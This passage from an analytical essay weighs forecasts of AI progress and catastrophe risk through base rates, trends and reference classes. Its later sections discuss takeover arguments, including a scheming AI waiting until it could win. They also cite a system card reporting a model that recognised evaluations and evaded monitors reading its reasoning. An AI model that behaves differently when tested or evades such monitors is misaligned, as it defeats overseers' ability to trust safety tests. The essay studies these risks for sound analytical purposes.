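Panellists who gave low probabilities often relied on the base rate, or how often something has happened in the past. One solution in 25 years implies about a 5% chance that anybody, with or without AI, would solve another in the 14 months after the survey. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom the institute interviewed for *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, thought even that rate was too high, because the problems had been open for about 100 years on average. One solution in a century implies about 1%. Panellists who gave high probabilities mostly ignored the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.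 They pointed to AI's rapid gains on mathematical tests and to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

The base rate was a poor guide to when the proof would come, but it might still give the right answer to the panel's question, which counts a solution only if the Clay institute has recognised it. The institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a proof from November 2026 cannot qualify by the end of 2027. Mayland had noticed this rule and gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. The institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution. A similar delay now would make the answer for 2030 "no", even though AI had helped to prove the result four years before.

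Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, which opened in October 2024, sets stricter conditions. It requires AI to work without human help and a journal to publish the result. The median forecast is December 2035, based on answers from only 17 people.

### Expecting a trend to slow down

For its later forecasts, the panel had a clear trend to work from. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of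 3.1 hours, close to both year-end forecasts.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the record doubles about every seven months, and at that pace it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. But the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. The median answers to the two questions may have come from different people, but as a group the experts seem to have expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply. By December 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a looser standard than METR's 80% success rate.

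It is reasonable to expect a slowdown, since trends do break and errors grow with the length of the forecast, but a forecaster needs a reason to expect the break at a particular time. Without one, the date may come from habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a long-standing tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. It reports that the median in large surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey, and it leaves open whether this reflects new evidence or the old habit. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The 2047 and 2050 dates were each 24 years away when people gave them. Habit would produce this pattern, but it may be a coincidence, since the surveys asked different people about different definitions.

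Even people who tried to extrapolate the trend often forecast too little progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026, which he had presented as a continuation of the trend, were also too low. His ranking deserves less weight than the tournament's because he chose which forecasts to score and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Both rankings, however, place superforecasters behind the experts.

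### The revisions of November 2026

The largest recent change in forecasts came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and have no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the group member with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

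Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. They converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in the most aggressive version of their own model.

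They then reached similar dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |

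These are all trend forecasts or models built on trends, and none uses a base rate. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because several depend on data from the same company. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, a twofold total speed-up gives the update's figure of 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8), but a total of 1.3 gives only 1.2. A large part of the revision therefore depends on one uncertain estimate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

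The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one member's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change in August. Good forecasters revise in response to evidence, but anyone planning around the latest date should expect it to move again.

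Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. The AI Futures Project relied on the same kind of evidence, so the experts' view does not independently confirm its forecast.

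Few forecasters had expected a large acceleration. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), participants had to suppose that AI was already better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. Even then, the median expert gave a threefold acceleration of AI progress a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 18%.

### Forecasts that came too early

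People who distrust such forecasts can point to decades of failed ones. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. It also includes the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. The archive leaves out forecasts that came true, so it cannot show how often early dates are wrong.

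AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records successes too. By September 2026, five of its 11 forecasts had been settled, and only the forecast of an Olympiad gold had come true. The four failed forecasts were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also grades a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the forecast about code looks more premature than wrong.

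Progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November 2026, however, the same group thought that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had assumed for that date, and estimated that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

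Driverless cars are the best-known case of a late arrival. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to the baseline the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel. The median expert on the panel forecast 7.3% for 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland, who was bolder than the panel about mathematics, was more cautious about cars. He assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He thought the experts' forecast was higher because they had underrated regulation and the work of expanding from city to city.

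### Capability and adoption

Mayland's two forecasts suggest that precedent predicts how quickly people use AI but not what it can do. The economic figures are consistent with that. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

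The division has exceptions. Simon's and Moravec's failed forecasts were about capability, as was the claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The evidence on adoption is also still thin. A low share of businesses using AI does not show that it is spreading as slowly as earlier technologies did. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and argues that AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure. The post gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

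The gap could be shorter partly because AI can help firms adopt it. A firm adopting computers had to hire specialists to install and secure them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do that job and train the staff as well. If so, the history of computer adoption would stop being a good guide just as AI became most useful. The adoption forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) don't assume anything so dramatic. The median forecast among 339 experts was that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030.

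A labour ministry worried about unemployment can reasonably take some comfort from the McKinsey figure, because slow adoption gives it more time. But a superhuman AI researcher would start work inside the company that trained it, where it would need no customers and few outside approvals. The share of ordinary firms using AI is almost no help in predicting when that could happen, so a safety regulator who relied on it would be using the wrong reference class.

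### A bad class or a misused trend?

The forecasts that underestimated the pace of capability progress went wrong in different ways. Counting failed years uses a flawed reference class because it treats success as equally likely in 2026 and 1966, although researchers in 2026 had vastly more computing power. In Davidson's table, counting computing power instead of years raised the central forecast for 2036 from 4% to 15%. The base rate for the Millennium problems has a similar flaw, because nearly all of the record behind it comes from mathematicians working without capable AI.

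The experts who expected METR's measure to slow down had a suitable trend but did not follow it. Todd followed what he took to be the trend and still predicted progress that was too slow, perhaps because he measured the trend badly or because progress sped up. *AI 2027* assumed a strong acceleration and predicted progress that was too fast in its first year. A steady trend would have been a better guide to the last few years than a base rate, but these cases do not show that it will remain the best guide if AI is now accelerating its own development.

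A government does not have to decide which method is right before it prepares. Suppose a minister gives the AI Futures Project's approach only a one-in-five chance of being sound, and otherwise trusts the count of failed years. The middle of the group's range for AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 is 50%, and the count of failed years gives 0.3% for AGI in 2027. The mixed forecast is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 10%

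Nearly all of that 10% comes from the forecast that the minister thinks is probably wrong.

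## Which past cases should the risk of AI catastrophe be judged by

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can at least follow measured trends. There is no such trend for the chance of a catastrophe, because AI has never wiped out humanity or permanently taken control from it, the two outcomes people fear most. Anyone who wants to start from precedent has to use other kinds of cases, and the different sides of the debate have chosen very different ones.

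### Five reference classes for extinction

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) gathers dozens of candidates. It estimates the chance that AGI much more capable than people would cause human extinction within 50 years, using five classes:

| Class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Species that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
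| Previous technologies | Inventions that might once have seemed able to end humanity | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Deaths in reported AI incidents | 0 to 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, biological attacks | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

(For AI systems, Freitas-Groff gives 0.1% as the top of the range, but that is the ten-year figure. Fifty years at the highest annual rate gives 0.5%.)

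The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The species class compares humanity to the animals already living in a place when a more capable species arrives. Its figure could be too low for AI, which might surpass people by more than people surpassed mammoths. It could also be too high, because people get to design AI, an advantage mammoths did not have over humans. The known extinction threats probably give too low a figure, because AI might pursue goals, unlike an asteroid.

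Freitas-Groff puts little trust in the other evidence. The highest of the product figures is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, 58.5%, but most recalls are nothing like a catastrophe. The AI incidents include too few deaths to show how likely very deadly incidents are. A bell curve fitted to them gives zero chance of an incident that kills eight billion people, while one Pareto curve gives about 1 in 10,000 per year. Neither curve fits the data well.

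Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, then to the known threats, and combines all five classes in two ways. The weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75%. The weighted geometric mean is 0.03%, more than 100 times lower. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), raises the odds to the power of their class's weight, multiplies the results and converts the product back into a probability. The geometric mean is so much lower because a tiny number greatly reduces a product but hardly affects a sum.

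If the reference classes are rival hypotheses and the forecaster does not know which is right, the arithmetic mean is correct, because the overall risk is the average of the risks under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability that the hypothesis is true. Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean, but for pooling the opinions of several people.

Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable choices of reference class give risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and offers these figures as a starting point for adjustment. Most of the classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%, but several give risks far too large to ignore.

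Separate estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI would come to control average 16% to 26%. One of the reference classes behind them is governments and corporations, on the theory that an organisation is more intelligent than any individual. Such control would not necessarily be bad, since people might still decide how AI used the resources.

### Moving the boundary of one class

The answer from the species class depends on which newcomers belong in it. About half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by other apes or monkeys, so including them spreads the same losses over more newcomers. Freitas-Groff tried the great apes and all primates. The great apes leave out the gibbons, which are apes too, and adding about 20 species of gibbon gives the third row of this table:

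| Newcomers in the class | Number of species | Average share of megafauna species lost per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 50% |
| Great apes | 8 | 6.3% |
| Great apes and gibbons | About 28 | 1.8% |
| All primates | 450 | 0.1% |

Including gibbons cuts the great-ape estimate by about 70%, although it adds no information about AI. Counting genera (groups of closely related species) instead of species raises the estimate. About 67% of megafauna genera died out, and the great apes belong to only four genera, so the average is 17%.

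Chimpanzees belong in the reference class if large brains and tool use make a newcomer dangerous, but not if the danger comes from building up technology over generations. Biological facts alone can't determine which boundary is right, because the choice depends on a theory of how AI would cause harm, which is an inside view.

It is also unclear which species humans should be compared with. People are large and breed slowly, like the megafauna, but they are also numerous and live almost everywhere, like rats. The largest animals lost 50% of their species, whereas mammals as a whole are projected to lose 16% over the next century.

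Estimates based on previous technologies are just as sensitive to how the cases are counted. No invention has ended humanity, so Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of extinction at 1/(2n + 2) after n inventions that didn't cause it. The result is 5% if the threatening inventions are grouped into nine categories and 0.6% if all 81 are counted separately.

### AI as a normal technology

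The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) adds the car. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI will probably change the world gradually and that people should not treat it as a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, as electricity was in transforming society.

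Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the delay between an invention and its effects. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, their early adoption, and people's later adaptation to them. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to protect against catastrophe, because a system that misinterpreted its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

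Narayanan and Kapoor do not use their comparison with electricity to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, however. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI risk has "no useful reference class" and no precise model, so every probability is a personal judgement. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a speculative risk, because further research might show that the risk is zero. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends resilience, the ability to adapt to harms nobody foresaw, over "the false comfort of prediction".

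The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI tools for detecting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure doesn't measure how much they relied on it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and it was soon back in service with millions of users. The group is most concerned about adoption by AI companies, governments and armies, which could do the most with a powerful system.

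The AI Futures Project also rejects a separate category of speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters also disagree widely about how likely that is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

The group uses the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the virus, and "base-raters", who trusted that most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The growthers were right. The group admits that it could have chosen a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, but answers that uncertainty is never a reason to act as if one were certain of safety. That is true, but one pandemic isn't enough to show how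 often well-argued fears come true.

Covid shows that a slow start doesn't guarantee a modest outcome. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point in response to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this would not show that AI belongs with past technologies.

### Only one attempt

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make much more alarming comparisons in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI with space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, with nuclear reactors, where a reaction can escalate faster than operators can respond, and with computer security, where an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw.

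The LessWrong discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces a supplement to the book that sets out the main argument:

1. Researchers can safely test AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone.
2. Their safety methods must then work on AI that is strong enough to do so.
3. The stronger AI has a real opportunity to take over, which the weaker one never had, so tests on the weaker one may not predict what the stronger one will do.
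4. If the methods fail at that point, nobody survives to correct them.

The supplement compares this to giving a co-worker, Bob, pretend power over a town to test whether he would make a safe dictator. Bob knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

The LessWrong writer, who works on AI alignment, finds this scenario unlikely. Companies release many generations of AI, each a little more capable and more widely used than the last, so bad tendencies should cause small failures before they cause large ones. Small failures would be absent only if every generation hid its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. If disaster came, people would already have missed many chances to prevent it.

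Defenders of the book reply that a sensible AI would wait until it could win. They also argue that even if progress is gradual, researchers may fix every failure they see and still not know what an AI will do when it could really take over.

Older failures offer some support to each side. Warnings preceded both the Tacoma collapse and the Shuttle accidents, as the post would lead us to expect, but engineers did not act on them in time. But bridges and shuttles cannot deliberately hide a weakness, so these cases do not show whether a scheming AI would give any warning.

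The book's comparison cases also support a much lower risk than its title claims. About one in four of the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied failed on their first launch. Having only one attempt would make the first failure final, whereas a rocket company can build another rocket, but it would not make failure more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares get from a risk of about one in four to near-certain extinction by also claiming that probe designers have strong theories of how their machines work and AI researchers do not. This may be correct, but it is an argument about AI itself, which the record of space probes cannot establish.

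### When an outside view applies

Yudkowsky had been arguing about comparisons between AI and past cases for two decades. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he argued that an outside view needs cases that are almost independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one barrel. He thought nothing in the past was similar enough to AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the article they were discussing did not include this condition.

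Hanson took his own outside view in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics of the Singularity*, where he described history as a series of abrupt jumps to faster growth and thought machine intelligence could cause another. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. From this he projected that the next economy would double every one or two weeks. The result is sensitive to the method, since dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives between three and 14 weeks.

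Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people can always find a reference class that suits their conclusion. He called this "reference class tennis". One LessWrong user had grouped predictions of an AI revolution with other beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had supposedly come true. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design. Whatever happened, someone could claim afterwards to have chosen the right comparison.

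He accepted outside views for problems like homework. If students have repeatedly planned to finish ten days early and finished one day early, their next assignment will probably go the same way. The old assignments resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. This is close to the condition of exchangeability, which none of Freitas-Groff's five classes meets. For example, AGI differs from a species of mammal much more than most mammal species differ from one another.

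Hanson had already answered part of this in *Parsing the Parable* (2008). He agreed that outside views become less useful when people are more uncertain about which cases to include, but argued that uncertainty weakens inside views too, because people who take them also have to decide which factors matter and how. In the comments on Yudkowsky's later post, he wrote that he had never wanted his projection to end the discussion.

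Hanson's point matters because people often treat the lack of good comparators as evidence for whichever detailed story they already believe. Yudkowsky can show that Hanson's projection is weak without making his own any stronger. In that post he drew only vague predictions from causal reasoning, which was consistent with his own argument, but a confident forecast of extinction needs much more support.

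Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has suggested that forecasters stop using the term "outside view". People now use it for reference class forecasting, but also for following a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that an idea sounds too strange. Most of the evidence for outside views comes from reference class forecasting. Someone who dismisses AI risk because it sounds like science fiction can therefore call this an outside view and gain credibility from evidence for a method they haven't used.

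Kokotajlo's suggestion to stop using the term "outside view" helps in practice, because anyone who names a reference class instead invites questions about which cases it includes and how they turned out. Opponents argue that speakers usually make clear what they mean, and that a ban would not prevent misuse because people could just as easily call a loose analogy a "reference class".

### Can a claim of novelty be refuted?

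Critics make the more serious charge that people who insist AI is different can dismiss any objection. They can say that superintelligence is unlike earlier technologies, that a sufficiently intelligent system will get around any practical obstacle, and that current AI is too weak for its good behavior to count. A claim defended this way can never be refuted, so the lack of a refutation is no evidence that it is true. The critics add that scholars still disagree about the effects of past technologies even with full records, which makes confident deductions about a future one look reckless.

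One way to test the charge is to ask what evidence each side would accept against its own view. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction clearly failed, that would count against their view that human ability is already close to the limit in such areas. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. If that has not happened by 2035, the group will have been wrong about the pace, though not necessarily about the danger.

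The claim that AI risk has no useful reference class is much harder to test, because anyone who makes it has already ruled out every past disaster as irrelevant. The claim that AI is different rules out comparison just as completely.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the most open to the charge, because their argument concerns a moment that no test can reproduce. The LessWrong post's author asked what evidence from current AI would change such expectations. One reader suggested near-zero failure rates on safety tests, or a full understanding of how a small early language model works, but said that even this would probably not change their overall view.

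Under probability theory, if finding signs of scheming in weaker models would raise someone's estimate of the risk from powerful AI, a proper search that finds none must lower it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a powerful AI would turn on people. They expect weaker models to show signs of scheming 80% of the time if the danger is real and 40% of the time if it is not. Finding such signs should raise their estimate to 67%, and finding none should lower it to 25%. Neither pessimists nor optimists can therefore count a model's behaviour as evidence when it supports their view but dismiss the opposite behaviour as uninformative.

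The charge means that the pessimists must support their confidence with evidence for each step of their argument, not with the failure of other people's analogies. It does not show that they are wrong, because if there really is only one attempt, the decisive evidence would come too late to use.

### If no class is privileged

As with cost overruns, a forecaster can mix the classes instead of choosing one, which means taking their weighted arithmetic mean. Each class adds its weight multiplied by its risk, and none can add less than zero, so the total is at least as large as any one contribution. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% weight to a class with a 20% risk. The overall risk is then at least

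0.1 × 20% = 2%

however safe the other classes are. Somebody who wants to put the risk below 0.1% must give the dangerous class a weight of less than 0.5%, which requires great confidence that the comparison is wrong.

A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 20% should put the overall risk at no less than 2%. But if the risk is one in a million under all the other classes, the weighted geometric mean of the odds is only about 1 in 290,000.

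Mixing classes also preserves fat tails, because the class with the fattest tail accounts for almost all of the chance of the most extreme losses, even if it has little weight. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a class of losses with a tail index of 3 and 10% to a fatter-tailed class with an index of 1.1, both starting from the same loss. The second class accounts for about 90% of the chance of a loss more than 10 times the starting point, and 99.9% of the chance of a loss more than 100 times the starting point.

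The obvious objection is that any alarming analogy can now set the result. Somebody could invent a reference class in which disaster always happens, give it a 5% weight, and get a minimum risk of 5%. Reassuring classes cannot cancel this out, because no class can have a risk below zero. The weights must add up to 100%, so each new analogy takes weight from the others, but this is little protection if people assign weights merely to seem open-minded.

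The weight on a class should therefore depend on how well the class fits past outcomes. Suppose the 20% class describes threatening inventions in general and starts with a weight of 10%, and the only rival class puts the risk at 0.1%. Humanity has survived the nine categories of threatening invention that Freitas-Groff counted. The chance of surviving all nine is 13% if each carried a 20% risk (0.8 to the ninth power) and 99% if each carried a 0.1% risk. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the 20% class falls to 1.5%, and the minimum risk falls from 2% to 0.3%. If the 81 inventions count separately, the 20% class loses almost all its weight.

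Defenders of the 20% estimate can answer that the record of earlier inventions is irrelevant because none of them could form plans or resist correction. That would be a good reason to restrict the reference class to systems with those abilities, provided the defenders apply the same restriction to the cases that support their estimate. They would then have to give up the space probes and reactors as evidence of how often such systems fail, and could no longer derive the 20% from the failure rate of ordinary machines.

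## Testing AI development part by part for misleading precedents

Nothing in the past resembles AI development as a whole, but a forecaster can apply the six-step procedure to its parts, some of which have closer precedents. Four of them have quite different histories:

| Part | Nearest comparators | What is new | Do past data cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Power stations, grid connections, earlier data centres | Size and speed of construction | Mostly |
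| Capability research | Earlier AI research, done by people | AI does some of the research | Only up to late 2025 |
| Safety work | Earlier models, first in tests and then in use | The model can recognise a test | Partly, and less with each new model |
| First operation beyond human ability | First flights of rockets | The system can plan, and people cannot check all its work | Hardly at all |

### Data centres and power

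An AI data centre consists mostly of things that builders have made many times, such as halls, transformers, cooling systems and rows of nearly identical computers, but its size is less familiar. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating site, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of IT power in September, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

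When a data centre is larger than any before it, a forecaster should ask which problems grow with size. Adding a hall puts no extra strain on the other halls, unlike lengthening a bridge, which strains the whole structure. But the halls share a grid connection, and few grids have had to supply so much power to one customer.

The choice of reference class probably matters more than the size. Solar plants ran 1% over budget on average, and 2% of them ran more than 50% over. For IT projects, the figures were 73% and 18%. A data centre resembles a solar plant because it repeats standard units, and an IT project because its computers have to work together. Weighting the solar class at 70% and the IT class at 30% gives an average overrun of 23% and a 7% chance of going more than 50% over. If the site needs its own nuclear plant, a forecaster should budget for that separately, using nuclear power's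 much worse record.

The main surprise so far is that growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Someone who continued the 2023 trend for two years would have expected 36-fold growth instead of about sixfold.

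We can be fairly confident in using ordinary construction records to forecast the cost and delay of data centres, but they are a poor guide to when AI will reach a given ability. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Models also improve through better methods, so a data centre that opens a year late may delay AI progress by much less than a year.

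### Capability research

AI now speeds up AI research, which people used to do almost entirely by themselves. Forecasters can test whether the older record still applies by using it to predict the newest cases.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. Its eight open-ended problems in AI research included choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test described experiments in words, and the same separate AI always wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

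The score is a compute multiplier:

compute the expert needs to reach a result / compute the model needs to reach the same result

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a result and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. When two attempts end at different results, Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the worse result.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because it uses their average over six runs but the best human attempt. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

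The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Over nine months, the old pace gives a 1.6-fold rise and the new pace an eightfold rise, so a forecast based on the older models would have been far too low.

Scoring the same runs by the quality of the final result gives a different answer. By that measure, models have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change in pace. Both findings can be right if models now reach the expert's level much sooner but don't get much further. Reaching that level sooner helps a laboratory a lot if it is short of computing power, but a laboratory seeking results that nobody has reached needs models that get further.

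The faster trend also covers too short a period to extrapolate very far. The confidence interval for its doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so if the trend continued for a year, the multiplier would rise between fivefold and 130-fold.

Real research rarely comes with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though a drop that size on four problems could be chance. They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may not reflect a limit on AI. Problems that take 40 hours of computing may not need original ideas.

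Choosing which problems to work on is a separate skill, and AI seems weaker at it:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.
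- Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared AI proposals written from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This measures resemblance to human work, however, and a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.
- In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

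A part of a project that AI doesn't speed up can limit how much faster the whole project goes. Suppose experiments take 70% of a project's time and choosing problems takes 30%. If AI makes the experiments ten times faster but doesn't speed up choosing problems, the project goes only 2.7 times faster (1 / (0.3 + 0.07)).

Evidence from inside the companies could settle how much faster research has become, but outsiders see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has stated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, but this figure does not show how much sooner those tasks finish.

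Forecasts of how efficiently AI designs experiments are clearly too slow if they rely on the record before December 2025. Whether AI research as a whole has moved outside its past range is much less certain, and confidence in either answer should be low. A sudden improvement in final results, or in choosing problems, would be a good reason to stop relying on the old record.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

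Developers test each model before release and see afterwards how it behaves, so earlier models could show how well tests predict behaviour in use. But a model may recognise a test and act differently, which a car in a crash test cannot do.

In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes its tests of the model, OpenAI reports more signs than before that the model recognized when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, it scored about the same as its predecessor.

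Similar scores from two models need not mean similar behaviour. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, r its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and u its rate when it does not. The rate in testing is

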